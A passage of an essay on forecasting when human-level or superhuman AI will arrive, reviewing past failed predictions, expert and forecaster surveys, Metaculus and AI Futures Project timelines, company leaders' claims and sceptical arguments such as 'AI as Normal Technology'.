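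Kelly found that in half the cases the forecaster would live to the predicted date of the Singularity, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This test is much looser than Maes's, because a 25-year-old would pass it by naming any year in the next 75.

Kelly's list also contains serious errors. It gives Bostrom's date as 2004, but he had spread his probability over the whole century. In his paper, 2004 is only the earliest year in which he expected hardware to match the brain. Yudkowsky appears with 2005, the lower end of a range that ran to 2020. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky appears with 2070, although he had also said "5 to 500" years. Kurzweil appears with 2045, but the relevant date is when he expected the technology to extend life, about a decade earlier. Kelly gave no references for the dates, and he left out Turing and Good. A search for the word "Singularity" also misses people who never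 used it but expected superintelligent machines long after their own deaths.

Armstrong and Sotala, who had better data, estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so hope of immortality doesn't explain the dates in general. It may still have influenced individuals, such as Yudkowsky when he guaranteed in 2001 that nobody under forty would die of old age.

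### What failed dates can show

The failure of the 2008 date lowers trust in Yudkowsky's method and in anyone who uses it now, but it doesn't show that 2030 is wrong. If a man at a bus stop has said every ten minutes for an hour that the bus will come in ten minutes, the other passengers can conclude that he doesn't know the timetable, but not that the bus won't come in the next ten minutes.

The length of the wait is evidence in its own right. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2013 model by Fallenstein and Mennen that relies mainly on the age of the field. They were estimating the time until a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent, but the same reasoning can apply to the machine itself. In a simple version, if people have already waited T years, the chance that the wait ends in the next n years is:

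n / (T + n)

After 60 years without success, the formula gives a one-half chance of success within the next 60, which agrees with their median. The field is now about 70 years old, so the chance of success in the next four years would be 4/74, or about 5 per cent. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows only how long people have tried to build AI. But the formula would give the same answer if the best program of 2026 could only play chess, so a forecaster has to adjust it for what the machines can do.

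### Hardware, opinion and measured ability

Many older forecasts extrapolated from hardware progress. According to AI Impacts' list, Good predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1993, give or take a decade, partly because components were getting cheaper and faster. Moravec wrote in 1978 that hardware equal to a brain would be cheaply available in ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. Both dates passed without human-level AI. In 1988, David Waltz expected the hardware in 2017 and thought the AI might take another twenty years, so he could still be right. Most of the error in these forecasts came from guesses about how much hardware intelligence needs and how long the software would take.

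Even experts who look excellent can predict badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, made wildly inaccurate predictions, though theirs would have seemed the most reliable available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, was far more perceptive about its difficulties. The paper concludes that explicit models generally predict better than unaided judgment. It also reports how volunteers marked the predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own marking of them was very inaccurate, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster mark predictions.

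Forecasts of measured AI ability provide some of the feedback that earlier forecasters lacked. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, later checked his own predictions and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). In August 2025, he had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

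Todd found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these, so the median was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

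Recent forecasters have thus mostly underestimated progress, whereas the early ones overestimated it. This makes it harder to dismiss near dates as hype. However, Todd's comparison covers only about 18 months, and many of the questions concern tests that a computer can mark.

Accuracy in these short forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right over a longer period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much difference a high score would make, and another year of scores may not settle that disagreement.

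### How a question's wording moves the date

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers to this question gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

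Other respondents estimated when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50 per cent date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

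Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Whatever the reason, many of the researchers cannot have had a settled date in mind.

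Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. In the question about tasks, researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also use judgment when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The 2047 date depends on all these choices, so it is much less precise than it looks.

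Readers can also misunderstand an answer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert on a panel gave only a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario anyway, would have answered 25. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, later corrected the wording in its report.

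### Current forecasts

The same panel gave newer dates in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when.

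The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that they would. Assuming it happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), rising to 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts give some reason to think these dates are too late. Experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. At the growth rate METR reported in November, going from 3.1 hours to eight would take about five months. A panel member could accept all this and still believe that software tests are weak evidence about the other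 occupations.

Metaculus asks, "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" In July 2026 the central estimate was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The Decoder explains that a weakly general system must do things a typical college graduate finds easy, such as answering the mathematics questions in a college entrance exam from a picture. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus forecasters once expected such a system in October 2042. About a year later they expected it in January 2026, almost 17 years sooner. Their July 2026 estimate put it 20 months after that January date.

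The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates repeatedly. It moved them later after publishing *AI 2027* in 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also looked for alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers, and they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up.

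At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is the closest of these to the event Vinge predicted.

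METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. If progress has doubled in pace and AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that figure by November. They concluded that the model was wrong. But METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3, and the same calculation then gives about 1.2. Their other extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use data from Anthropic, so the agreement among them is weaker support than it seems.

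| Who | When they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 10% by 2037; 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
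| Metaculus | July 2026 | First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | First general AI | 8 November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts are about different events, which explains only some of this spread. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar than the panel does and still expect a machine to meet it decades sooner. The panel answered before METR's report, so the gap may narrow when its members next update their forecasts.

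### What company heads expect

Wladawsky-Berger reports that leaders of AI companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it might come within five years and still needed one or two breakthroughs. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has predicted it for the end of 2026.

Musk had expected AI to be more intelligent than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as wrong. By September it had judged five well-known forecasts, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrongly predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by then. The site picks the most publicised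 predictions, so its success rate of one in five is probably not typical of AI forecasts.

Amodei's forecast also missed by a fairly small margin at his own company, where Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code in May 2026. This fits Todd's judgment that company heads were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected their six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done well. For 2030, it matters whether such delays add a year or multiply the wait. Adding a year would move a forecast of 2028 to 2029, but tripling the wait would turn Hassabis's five years into 15.

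Company heads have an obvious interest in predicting early dates, because they need investors to pay for data centres that today's products may not justify. Investors have a similar interest. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark the prediction a year later. By the report's own marking, two of its ten predictions for the previous year came true, five partly did and three failed.

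However, company heads also see models that nobody outside their companies has tested, and exaggeration does not always serve their interests. In August Anthropic publicly described a smaller acceleration than METR later estimated. An early date also helps the case of Lifland and colleagues, who want governments and companies to pause AI. A forecaster's interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show which way the forecast is wrong.

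### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case against early dates in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and each takes time.
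2. Widespread use takes decades because organisations have to change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, companies and regulators move more slowly still.
4. Developers also need experience from the real world to improve their products. Self-driving cars had to become safer before they could drive more, and had to drive more before they could become safer.
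5. In some kinds of work, even a much better mind could not do much better than trained people with good tools, because the results depend heavily on chance.

They conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people can remain in control of it.

Their points about organisations and regulation concern when the world will change, not when a superhuman machine will exist. A company could have such a machine in 2030 while hospitals were still deciding whether to allow it. Many forecasters expect both strong AI and a fairly ordinary economy. Tetlock et al. (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but expected the American economy to grow only 2.5 per cent a year. Standard medium-term forecasts are about 2.0 per cent.

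The need for real-world experience is a better objection to arrival by 2030. The usual reply is that this need doesn't hold back AI research, because developers can use a new model the day they finish it and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's code supports this. But a machine that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work must also be good at medicine, law and management, where experience comes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger case against a machine that is superhuman at nearly everything than against one that is superhuman at AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might then find ways to learn the other fields from less experience, and people who expect a fast takeoff are counting on this.

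"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Its point about limits is right for some tasks. But a machine could merely match people at predicting elections, be far better at physics, mathematics and engineering, and so still outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

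Other sceptical evidence from 2026 concerns the gap between AI models' performance on tests and in jobs, which Naam also stressed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would a person's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Hong and colleagues blame part of the gap on developers who train models for the test.

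A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the jobs, since a report that misses a third of its requirements may be useless. But in an earlier attempt in February, AI failed every task that an Epoch AI researcher took from his own job, though he still expected it to succeed by the end of the decade. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results don't show how fast AI is improving, but they make it hard to argue that AI isn't getting better at this kind of work.

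### How the sceptics' predictions have done

Sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months later.

Wladawsky-Berger reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most cautious quarter of the experts gave this a 30 per cent chance, and the most optimistic quarter gave it 81 per cent. A single success cannot show that 30 per cent was unreasonable, but it favours the optimists' forecast, which gave it 2.7 times the probability (81/30).

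Sceptics have done better at forecasting the economy. Todd finds no large effects on output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But he expected this too, so it gives no reason to prefer the sceptics' view of when superhuman AI will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor put no date on their predictions about elections and persuasion. One clear success by AI would refute those predictions, but no amount of waiting could fully confirm them. By contrast, in December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.
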